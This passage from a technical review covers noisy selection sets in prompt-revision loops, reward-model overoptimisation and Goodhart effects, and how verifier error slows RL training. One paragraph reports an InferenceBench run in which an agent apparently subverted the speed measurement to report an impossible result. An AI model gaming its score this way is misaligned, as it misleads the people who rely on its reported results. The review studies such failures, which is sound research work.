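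Lock-in could protect a loop from bad rewrites or make it miss good ones, and it is unclear from the evidence which matters more. In the last ten generations of the runs with fully scored candidates, 16% of rewrites had a positive held-out effect, but only 1.7% beat the incumbent on the selection set. Most of the missed gains were under 1.8 points, so they may have been noise. Drawing new items every generation removes the hidden threshold, and Hu and Tang tried this on TREC with 64 items. The loops committed rewrites twice as often, but their held-out gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when they reused the items. The comparison was exploratory, with three runs on each side, and the loops with new items also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from. The result still suggests that fresh items may do harm when most proposals are bad and the rule accepts any apparent gain.

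### Whether a stricter acceptance rule helps

In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) blames the rule of accepting every change that raises the score on a small evaluation set. This amounts to running hundreds of significance tests on one dataset without correction, so the agent collects false improvements. The proposed replacement, also called PACE, is a sequential test that considers only the items on which the incumbent and the candidate get different results. It works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets half of the current wealth on the candidate at each such item. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The loop commits the candidate when the wealth reaches 20. The test is anytime-valid, which means the 5% limit holds however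 often one checks the result and whenever one stops.

ZayxShawn tested the rule on Qwen2.5 models that revised their prompts using 40 questions. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so there was one large improvement to find. Greedy loops made 3.0 to 3.4 commits per run, of which 30% to 42% brought no gain on 120 separate audit questions. PACE made only the one correct commit in each run. In a second experiment, no large gain was available, and the models sampled their answers at random. Greedy loops made 13 to 21 commits per run, 72% to 100% of which failed the audit, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE averaged less than one commit per run and stayed at the starting level. An audit with 120 questions cannot reliably classify changes of a point or two, but it can show that greedy loops gained nothing overall. An ordinary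 paired test with a fixed number of questions did about as well as PACE in both experiments.

Hu and Tang's pre-registered study compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules. One was McNemar's test, a paired significance test. Another, select-then-confirm, chose the best rewrite on half the items and required it to win again on the other half. The third was a Bayesian rule that took μ and s from a pilot. None of them beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points behind greedy and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points behind, though neither difference was significant when pooled over the four settings. McNemar's test almost never accepted a rewrite, so it lost 7.4 points of real gain on TREC with the 1.5B model and 12.3 with the 7B model. The pooled comparison could have detected an advantage of about 3 points for the Bayesian rule, so a smaller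 advantage remains possible.

Both papers find that greedy loops make many bad commits, but ZayxShawn mainly judges success by counting false commits, whereas Hu and Tang judge it by the quality of the final version. A rule can avoid nearly all false commits by also refusing most real improvements. This does no harm when a run contains one huge improvement or none, but on TREC several moderate improvements were available. The source of the noise may matter too. Hu and Tang's models answered deterministically and kept one score per instruction, so an instruction that scored well by luck kept that score, and the resulting lock-in could limit further commits by the greedy rule. When answers are sampled randomly, an instruction's score can change by luck from round to round.

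PACE's guarantee also applies only to each candidate separately, not to a whole run. It limits the probability of a false commit, assuming that the candidate does not depend on the items. Picking the best of four rewrites before the test, or reusing the items, breaks that assumption. Hu and Tang tried the published test only on isolated decisions. With 16 items, it gained 0.02 points per decision, while greedy lost 0.47. The test needs at least eight more wins than losses to commit a candidate, which 16 items rarely provide. A variant in their exploratory runs never committed anything with 16 items. With 64 items on TREC, the variant gained 16.0 points, close to greedy's 17.8.

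The fixed stake also limits the test's power. Suppose a candidate wins on 6% of items and loses on 4%, a real gain of 2 points. It wins 60% of the bets, but a gambler who stakes half of their wealth each time must win more than 63% to grow it in the long run. The test would therefore accept this improvement less than half the time, however many items it used. With smaller stakes and enough items, the test would detect it.

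### Prompt optimisers and better starting points

A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve, so starting from one makes a loop look better than it is. Hu and Tang therefore also started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from a competent instruction taken from one of its earlier runs. They used the same model to study two published prompt optimisers. GEPA revises a prompt by having a model reflect on failures, and returns the candidate with the best validation score. MIPROv2 generates a fixed set of instructions and searches among them. In both, the validation set serves as the selection set. Each cell of the table shows the gain on the selection set, followed by the gain on held-out items.

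| | TREC, 16 items | TREC, 256 items | Banking77, 16 items | Banking77, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy loop, competent start | 14.8 / −1.5 | 6.0 / 4.6 | 11.7 / 0.2 | 3.6 / 2.0 |
| GEPA, one-sentence start | 38.8 / 19.2 | 15.9 / 18.9 | 18.8 / 1.2 | 2.9 / 1.2 |
| GEPA, strong start | 25.0 / 1.6 | 3.0 / 0.8 | 25.0 / 4.1 | 3.7 / 1.9 |
| MIPROv2 | 11.2 / 5.8 | 12.1 / 11.4 | 5.0 / −1.6 | 2.5 / 0.1 |

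With 16 items, the apparent gain is a poor estimate of the real one. From a strong start, GEPA appeared to gain 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. These figures concern the validation scores GEPA uses for selection, whereas its published results come from separate test sets.

A larger validation set made GEPA's scores more accurate but did not measurably improve its prompts. Hu and Tang gave each run the same number of evaluations, so runs with 16 items could examine about ten times as many prompts as runs with 256. MIPROv2 searched nearly the same instructions with either set, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain.

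### The performance of the whole tuning procedure

A held-out score describes only the one prompt that a run produced. Someone choosing an optimiser, or deciding how large a tuning budget to set, may instead need to know how well the resulting prompts would work on average if the whole procedure were repeated on new development data. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the expected performance, on fresh tasks, of whatever the tuner returns with budget B.

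The SIREN method begins after the search has ended. The developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a pool of tasks that the search never used. SIREN splits this pool many times. In each split, it weights the candidates by their scores on one part, then measures their performance with those weights on the other. The final estimate is the average over the splits. A bootstrap, which reweights the tasks at random many times, gives confidence intervals, including for comparisons between budgets. In experiments with eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, reporting results with SIREN sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

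SIREN's guarantees take the completed search and its shortlist as given, so they leave out the variation between searches, which can be large. The standard errors that Hu and Tang report imply that the real gains of single runs on TREC, with the 1.5B model, had a standard deviation of about 8 points for 16 items and 2 points for 256. SIREN's weighting also keeps the result close to the average quality of the shortlist. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, a candidate that scores 80% receives 55% of the weight when its only rival scores 60%. A developer who intends to deploy the top scorer therefore needs a separate estimate for it. To estimate the full procedure, the developer has to run the tuner several times and test each result on held-out tasks.

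### Agents that build on gains that are not real

Agents that do research choose their next experiment by reading the results of the last one, often with no fixed rule for accepting a result. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, compared what agents concluded from their experiments with the logged results. One group of agents tried to train a small language model faster, and another tried to improve chip designs. Of the results that agents called improvements, only 16% on the training task and 29% on the chip task beat the run's previous best.

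On the training task these verdicts still carried some information, since only 1% of the results that agents called no improvement were real gains. But rerunning an unchanged configuration changed the result more than most configuration changes did. On the chip task the verdicts were uninformative, and 31% of the results on which agents gave no verdict were real gains. On the training task, later experiments still modified or extended 91% of the claimed improvements, and 194 of the 324 follow-up experiments (60%) built on a gain that was not real. Committing a change that brought no real gain can therefore waste the experiments that follow, even if the final score comes from a clean test set. Rerunning the unchanged configuration a few times would show an agent how large a difference must be to take seriously.

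### How to set up and audit a loop

A developer can choose the size of the selection set by using a short pilot to estimate two quantities: v, the share of tasks on which two versions get different results, and s, the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects. The standard error of a measured gain is about √(v/n), where n is the number of tasks. With n = v/s², noise is as large as the real differences between candidates, so the reliability is 0.5. Four times as many tasks raise it to 0.8. If v is 0.1, these two sizes are 40 and 160 tasks when s is 5 points, and 250 and 1,000 when s is 2 points. GEPA's results show that a larger set may not improve the outcome if it uses up the budget for search. A developer may reasonably search with a small set, but should not report the score on that set as the gain.

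Before the run, the developer should divide the tasks into three pools. The proposer is shown failures from the feedback pool, the selection set is used to choose which candidates to keep, and the audit set stays unused until the end. Tasks with different identifiers can still be duplicates. Hu and Tang found 12 TREC questions in their held-out set that also appeared, word for word, in the pool they drew the other sets from. Removing them did not change the conclusions, but a developer should check for duplicates before starting.

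Hu and Tang's audit scored only two versions, the starting instruction and the incumbent after 19 generations, on 64 items that had played no part in selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection items uses to score its candidates. The loops' own scores overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. The audit removed the bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. Shrinking the estimated gains using the loop's own logs needed no extra evaluations and removed most of the bias, but left a typical error of 10.7 points.

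An error of 5.7 points is nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points in those runs. It arises because the two versions got different results on roughly 17% of the items, and with 64 items those disagreements alone give a 95% interval of about 10 points either way. An audit of this size can expose a large false gain, but it cannot confirm a gain of 3 points, because that result is also compatible with a loss of 7. At the same rate of disagreement, a gain of 5 points needs about 280 audit items to reach two standard errors, and a gain of 3 points needs about 770.

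The report should give the held-out gain with its standard error next to the gain on the selection set. It should also state the size of the selection set, whether the loop reused it, and how many candidates and complete runs the developer tried. If the developer uses the audit set to choose the best of several runs or to decide when to stop, it becomes another selection set, and the developer needs unused tasks to measure the final figure.

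## How far a flawed score can be pushed

A larger task set does not correct errors in the score itself, and a developer who selects or trains hard enough will find them. How much the developer can gain before then depends mostly on the size and rarity of the largest errors and on which outputs have them.

### Measuring the pressure

The limit already given for the KL divergence of best-of-n selection follows from a short calculation. Rank everything the policy might write by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The best of n draws has a rank below u with probability u^n, so its density at u is n·u^(n−1), compared with 1 for a single random draw. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

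KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the formula gives a divergence of 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this widely used formula is an upper bound. The true divergence is lower if the policy often repeats itself, and it is zero if the policy always writes the same answer, because there is then nothing to select from.

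Selecting the best of n outputs can return only what the starting policy produced, and it makes no output more than n times as likely. Wahi compares this with training, which can turn an output that the policy would almost never write into its usual one, and with revising prompts. Limiting the length of a prompt revision does not usefully limit divergence from the starting policy, because one added line may transform the agent's behaviour while a long addition may change nothing. A person can at least read the new prompt, though its effects may still be hard to predict.

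Wahi uses three outputs to show why KL divergence is only a rough guide to exploitation. The outputs are equally likely and all worthless, but one of them gets an undeserved point, so the average overstatement is 0.33. Moving most of the probability to one of the other outputs produces a divergence of 0.28 nats and cuts the overstatement to 0.15. A much smaller move towards the overrated output produces a divergence of only 0.013 nats but raises the overstatement to 0.40. In general, if the errors all lie within a range of width M, the average overstatement can change by at most M × √(KL/2). It can never change by more than M, so this bound adds no information from 2 nats upwards, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 20.

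The effect of optimising a flawed score also depends on how common the overrated outputs are at the start. In another of Wahi's examples, a policy with five possible outputs has a mean true reward of 0.31. If the score overrates the two rarest outputs, best-of-n raises the true reward to 0.68 at n = 8, but the reward then falls towards 0.10 as n increases. If the score overrates the most common output, even best-of-2 lowers the true reward to 0.18.

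### One output in a thousand

Suppose true quality V is standard normal and the score equals V, except that one output in 1,000, chosen at random, gets 10 undeserved points. The correlation between score and quality is 0.95. A developer who reads 100 random outputs has a 90% chance of seeing no errors.

Ten points outweigh any likely difference in quality, so an inflated output wins whenever the n draws include one. If they include none, which has probability 0.999^n, the winner's quality averages c_n, the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. If they include k inflated outputs, the winner is the best of those k and averages c_k, which is zero for k = 1. Therefore

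mean true quality = 0.999^n × c_n + the sum over k of P(k inflated) × c_k

For n = 1,000, the first term is 0.368 × 3.24 = 1.19. The chances of two, three and four inflated outputs are 0.184, 0.061 and 0.015, so the sum is 0.184 × 0.56 + 0.061 × 0.85 + 0.015 × 1.03 + … = 0.18, and the total is 1.37.

| Draws (n) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats, at most) | 1.4 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
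| Chance of no inflated output | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.00005 |
| Winner's mean score | 1.62 | 3.22 | 7.69 | 11.50 |
| Winner's mean true quality | 1.52 | 2.27 | 1.37 | 1.50 |
| True quality with an error-free score | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 |

True quality peaks at about 2.3 near n = 140 and falls to about 0.9 near n = 2,600. It then recovers slowly, because the developer is now selecting the best of several inflated outputs. But only about ten of every 10,000 draws are inflated, so a developer who makes 10,000 draws is effectively choosing from about ten. Getting back to 2.3 takes about 55,000 draws.

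The size of the bonus determines whether extra draws can do harm. With scores measured in standard deviations of true quality, let b be the bonus and p the share of inflated outputs among those with score u. The expected true quality of outputs with that score is u − b × p. If true quality is normally distributed, p increases with u at the rate b × p(1 − p), so expected quality changes at the rate 1 − b² × p(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, this rate can be negative only if b is above 2. A bonus of up to two standard deviations therefore never makes extra draws harmful, however common it is. A larger bonus can, and its rarity determines how many draws that takes.

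Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Whether or Where?*. They show that drawing more samples can make best-of-n worse only if expected true quality falls somewhere as outputs rank higher by score. A defect confined to the top fraction δ of outputs has little effect until n approaches 1/δ, so a score that works well at n = 32 may fail at n = 1,000.

### Light and heavy tails

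The bonus in that example has a fixed size, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers errors with no upper limit. The outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error above x shrinks as x grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, this probability shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function, as 1/x³ does. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

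If the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³. The starting policy scores above 1,000 once in a billion outputs, and those outputs average 1,500. Raising their probability to 1% adds about 15 points to the mean score, with a divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of scores above 100,000 to one in 10,000 also adds about 15 points, but with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. In both cases, the remaining outputs keep their relative probabilities. If true quality is light-tailed and the heavy tail comes from error, average quality under such low-divergence policies stays at about its starting level or below, however high the average score. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

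If the score's distribution has light tails, limiting the KL divergence also limits how far the mean score can rise. For a normal distribution, the mean can rise by at most √(2 × KL) standard deviations, which is 0.55 at a divergence of 0.15 nats and 0.07 at 0.0024 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if error and quality are independent, both are light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit.

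They find the same divide when a developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold and then raises the threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than quality's, the average quality of the remaining outputs returns to its starting level. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, average quality grows without limit. With normal distributions, an output is more likely to reach a very high score by combining moderately good quality with a moderately lucky error than through an enormous error alone, so high scorers have some of each. When the error is heavy-tailed, one enormous error is the more likely route, and the outputs that have one are otherwise ordinary. *Take Goodhart Seriously* also compares the tails in its 2025 review, and notes that optimisation stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail.

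These theorems describe the limit of extreme pressure but give little information about what happens before it. In the example with the 10-point bonus, the error is bounded, so quality eventually rises without limit, but only after falling by more than half from an earlier peak. Heavy-tailed errors can also take strong pressure to lower quality. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n up to n = 512 with several heavy-tailed errors from the Student t family. Quality peaked and then fell with the heaviest tails, but was still rising at n = 512 with the lightest, although in theory it must eventually return to the starting average. With errors from the Laplace distribution, whose tail is exactly exponential, quality levelled off.

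Best-of-n is less exposed than training to the most extreme version of the problem. The first policy in the 1/x³ example made its rare outputs ten million times as likely, and best-of-n would need ten million draws to do the same. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a family of distributions, some of them heavy-tailed, the best score grows only as a power of log n. The score therefore cannot explode while divergence stays negligible, but the extra draws may still bring no real benefit.

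Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha, to see which case applies in practice. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, although Starling's results on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling would overrate. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. These results are reassuring but indirect, because the researchers measured the tail of the score rather than the tail of the error, and no search can cover every string.

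### Scores with no upper limit

*InferenceBench* (2026) gives AI agents two hours to make a language model run faster on one graphics processor. The score is the speed-up over a simple baseline and has no upper limit. In one run, the reported speed was 118 million tokens per second. The model has about 7 billion parameters and needs roughly 14 billion arithmetic operations per token, so that speed would require around a thousand times the processor's peak capacity. Based on the run's records, the agent appears to have subverted the measurement.

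The benchmark also checks that the model still answers questions about as accurately as before. This run passed with 122 correct answers out of 500, just above the threshold of 121.6. A separate judge, which inspects each run for cheating, flagged 11 of the 180 runs, and *InferenceBench* counted them as no speed-up. More time did not reliably help the agents. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged a 3.37-fold speed-up with two hours and a 3.24-fold speed-up with eight, partly because longer runs more often ended in a broken server or a flagged result.

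No real improvement could have outscored that run, so without the judge it would have ranked first in any comparison. Capping the score at 100 times the baseline would have limited the run's effect on the average, but it would still have ranked first, because the best agent averaged only a 12-fold speed-up on that task. A cap can also distort the goal. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent whose reward has a cap and a floor gets no extra reward for very large gains and no extra penalty for very large losses.

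No output can score higher than a pass on a pass/fail metric, so the results of best-of-n selection level off instead of declining as n grows. Suppose a policy solves a task in 5% of attempts, and the verifier accepts every right output and 2% of the wrong ones. About 72% of passing outputs are then right, and drawing more samples doesn't raise that share, because all passing outputs get the same score. If the policy solves the task in only 0.1% of attempts, about 5% of passing outputs are right.

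### When the error depends on quality

The theorems that guarantee rising quality assume that error is independent of quality, which is rarely plausible. In extremal Goodhart, for example, the score fails mainly on unusual outputs. A reviewer can judge an honest proposal well and still be fooled by a manipulative one, so the reviewer's errors are not spread randomly across proposals. Kwa and colleagues accept that real errors probably violate the assumption, and show that some natural ways of weakening it fail.

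The paper's counterexample shows that removing errors from a score can make selecting on it less effective. Let quality be standard normal and let the error be normal with a standard deviation of 2. If the two are independent, an output that scores 10 has an expected quality of 2, and expected quality keeps rising with the score. Suppose the error is then removed from every output whose quality is below −1 or above 1. This makes the score more accurate, but an output that scores 10 now almost certainly has a quality between −1 and 1 and a very large error, so its expected quality is below 1. (The paper gives 0 as the limit of expected quality as the score rises. The limit is actually 1, because the better outputs within the noisy range need a slightly smaller error to reach the same score, but expected quality still levels off.) Selection worked in the independent case only because good outputs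 were as likely as mediocre ones to have large errors in their favour.

Another objection is that "catastrophic" is too strong a word for ending up no better than the starting policy. The term echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network completely loses an old skill while learning a new one. If the score's error is independent of quality, the outcome cannot be worse than the start, because higher quality always improves an output's chance of being selected. But if the training was meant to make a model safe, leaving it no safer is still a serious failure, especially when the score has improved.

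Optimising a flawed score does real harm only if the score's error depends on true quality, but a simple dependence is enough. Gui and colleagues prove that if the error is normally distributed but varies most among bad outputs, best-of-n can select worse outputs than random selection does. In their simulations, the largest fall was 1.94 standard deviations of true quality, and one failing score still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

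They also tested 13 learned reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in Python programming. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points with Starling-7B and by 17.1 with InternLM2-7B. A Starling model of the same size was one of the two that had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues, so a light-tailed score does not rule out harm.

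### A bound based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved a guarantee that requires neither independence nor light tails. It uses the correlation r between score and quality under the starting policy, and the chi-squared divergence χ², which is the average of (new probability / old probability − 1)² over the starting policy's outputs. Making a very rare output vastly more likely raises the KL divergence only slightly, because KL depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, but it raises the chi-squared divergence a lot, because that depends on the ratio's square. In the 1/x³ example, the KL divergence fell from 0.15 to 0.0024 while the chi-squared divergence rose from about 100,000 to 10 million.

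The argument is short. Measure score and quality in standard deviations under the starting policy. The score is then r times the quality plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with quality. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the remainder's average by more than √χ². Any further gain in the score must come from quality:

gain in quality ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

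For best-of-n, χ² is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). In the example with the 10-point bonus, the formula guarantees a gain of 1.0 at n = 16, where the actual gain is 1.7. At n = 1,000 it guarantees 0.6, and the actual gain is 1.4. By n = 2,600 it no longer guarantees any gain.

The method's weak point is the estimate of r. A developer who calculates it from 500 random outputs has a 61% chance of seeing no inflated output and concluding that the score is perfect. Keeping χ² small also prevents the policy from making rare outputs much more common, even good ones, so the method suits a starting policy that is already capable.

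### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured how true quality changes with pressure across many reward models. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the oracle. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against each small reward model and recorded the oracle's score. Writing d for √KL, they found

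best-of-n: oracle gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: oracle gain = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If quality peaked at n = 100, for example, it would return to its starting level at about n = 5 million. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

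Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality declined more slowly. The size of the language model mattered less, and models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Both improvement and overoptimisation took far more divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare methods. A KL penalty did not improve the oracle score at a given divergence. It only made training converge sooner, an effect similar to early stopping, although this result may depend on the training settings.

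The curves fall, although quality should be able to keep rising in the long run if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that these reward models' errors depended on quality. The same kind of decline appears without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences.

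Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and the developer learns about them from M pairwise comparisons. A fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. With a divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

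σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

and a well-designed method gets within a constant factor of this. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more pressure cannot help, because the data do not contain enough information to identify better responses. The divergence budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, or roughly ten times as many draws in best-of-n.

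Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the oracle and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain closely followed √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest model, log M fitted about equally well, but M and √M fitted much worse. More data therefore helps little. In the theory, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. The researchers tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning, but they did not train a policy or use human preferences.

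### Stopping before the decline

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why the true reward can rise and then fall as an agent is trained on a proxy. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. In a finite environment, the possible lists form a solid shape with flat sides, and any reward function is a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, both rise at first. When the policy reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and move along that side, and the new direction may still raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

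A small example has two features, each between 0 and 1: x is the quality of a patch and y is the length of its explanation. The proxy is x + 0.5y and the true reward is x − 0.2y, because readers dislike padding. Starting from zero, an optimiser that follows the steepest increase in the proxy reaches x = 1, y = 0.5, where the true reward is 0.9. Quality can't rise any further, so the optimiser can raise the proxy only by lengthening the explanation. At y = 1, the proxy has risen from 1.25 to 1.5 and the true reward has fallen from 0.9 to 0.8.

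Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for a developer who knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible slope. Beyond that point, some true reward within θ of the proxy would start to fall. In the example, the angle is 38 degrees and the steepest slope is 1.12, so the threshold is 0.69. The gain per unit is 1.12 on the first stretch and 0.5 on the second, so training stops at the corner, where the true reward is highest.

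Without the stopping rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments in small simulated environments such as grid worlds. The rule prevented every such fall, but it often stopped training too early, losing on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It also requires a correct limit on the angle, and estimating the occupancy measure takes a lot of computation in large environments. The rule makes most sense where a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement.

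A developer with some trusted labels can be more selective about when to limit n. For each combination of task and reward model, Gui and colleagues used half of the labelled prompts to check whether the top-scoring answers were worse than average. If they were, the researchers used the same half to choose a limit on n and measured its effect on the other half. In the six combinations that failed this check, the limit raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points compared with best-of-32. The average gain over all 65 combinations was 0.9 points, because most needed no limit.

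## How much random error evaluation and training each tolerate

Hard optimisation exploits a verifier's errors when they depend on the output. It cannot exploit random errors, because a verifier that makes only random errors is as likely to reject one correct output as another, and as likely to accept one incorrect output as another. Random errors still do harm, and the harm differs between evaluation and training.

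### One verifier, two uses

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones. Its false negative rate is 0.1 and its false positive rate is 0.3. If an agent's true pass rate is p, its measured pass rate is

q = 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p

The slope of this line, 0.6, is Youden's index, J. It is the difference between the two acceptance rates, which equals 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong outputs equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong outputs more often.

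In an evaluation, this verifier turns true pass rates of 50% and 60% into measured rates of 60% and 66%. Both measured rates are too high, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but the better agent still scores higher on average. The smaller gap is harder to distinguish from sampling error. With a perfect verifier, the gap reaches two standard errors when each agent attempts about 196 tasks. With this verifier, it takes about 516 tasks, or 2.6 times as many. The number of tasks needed grows roughly as 1/J².

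The ranking is reliable only if the verifier makes errors at the same rates for both agents. If it accepted 45% of the weaker agent's wrong outputs instead of 30%, that agent would score 67.5% and rank above the stronger one. Testing on more tasks would then only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Suppose a developer uses the same verifier as a reward, on a task the model solves once in eight attempts. On average, a group of 16 rollouts contains two correct outputs and 14 wrong ones. The verifier passes an average of 1.8 of the correct ones and 4.2 of the wrong ones, so 70% of the rewards go to wrong outputs. Training still pushes the model towards correct outputs, because a correct output is three times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one.

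### From Youden's index to the speed of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how fast training moves under GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which in a large group is σ = √(q(1 − q)). A right output's expected reward is higher than a wrong one's by J, so its expected advantage is higher by

J/σ

On a task with a 50% pass rate, this gap is 1.22 for the example verifier and 2 for a perfect one. On the task with a 12.5% pass rate, it is 1.24 for the example verifier and 3.02 for a perfect one. Noise therefore removes a larger share of the signal on hard tasks. GRPO normally amplifies a rare success by dividing by a small standard deviation, but false positives make passes more common, which increases the standard deviation.

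The next step is to see what the gap does to w, the share of wrong outputs. Let z be the log-odds of a wrong output, log(w/(1 − w)), and suppose training adjusts z directly. A wrong output with advantage A pushes z by A(1 − w), and a right output with advantage A pushes it by −Aw, since these are the derivatives of the outputs' log-probabilities multiplied by A. The average push is −w(1 − w) × J/σ. A small change in z changes w by w(1 − w) times as much, so with learning rate η,

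rate of change of w = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

Every factor after the minus sign is positive except possibly J, so J alone decides the direction. If J is above 0, the share of wrong outputs falls towards zero. If J is 0, there is no systematic change. If J is below 0, wrong outputs take over. (A model that never solves the task has w = 1, and the rate is zero whatever the verifier.)

Rad and colleagues conclude that, for any positive J, noise changes how long training takes but not its final result. By this equation, the example verifier needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one to raise the model's success rate from one in eight to one in two.

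The table compares evaluation and training when a verifier errs at the same rate on right and wrong outputs. The last column gives the number of training steps needed for the same progress, relative to a perfect verifier, on a task with a 50% pass rate.

| Verdicts flipped | J | Tasks needed to tell 50% from 60% | Relative training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 196 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 309 | 1.25 |
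| 20% | 0.6 | 552 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1,246 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4,996 | 5 |

At a 40% flip rate, an evaluation with a few hundred tasks is nearly useless for comparing these agents, while training is slow but possible. This comparison slightly overstates training's tolerance for error, because the equation ignores sampling noise. With small groups, individual training steps also vary more relative to the progress they make.

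Low values of J are common among learned verifiers. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) tested two reward models for mathematics and one for code, counting a positive score as a pass. The models' error rates give J values of 0.59 and 0.46 for mathematics and 0.24 for code. The researchers made the wrong answers by inserting mistakes into right ones, so the values could differ on mistakes that a policy makes itself.

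### A test on Python tasks

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, using 8 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They treated the unit test results as correct and randomly changed the verdict on individual rollouts at set rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

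| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

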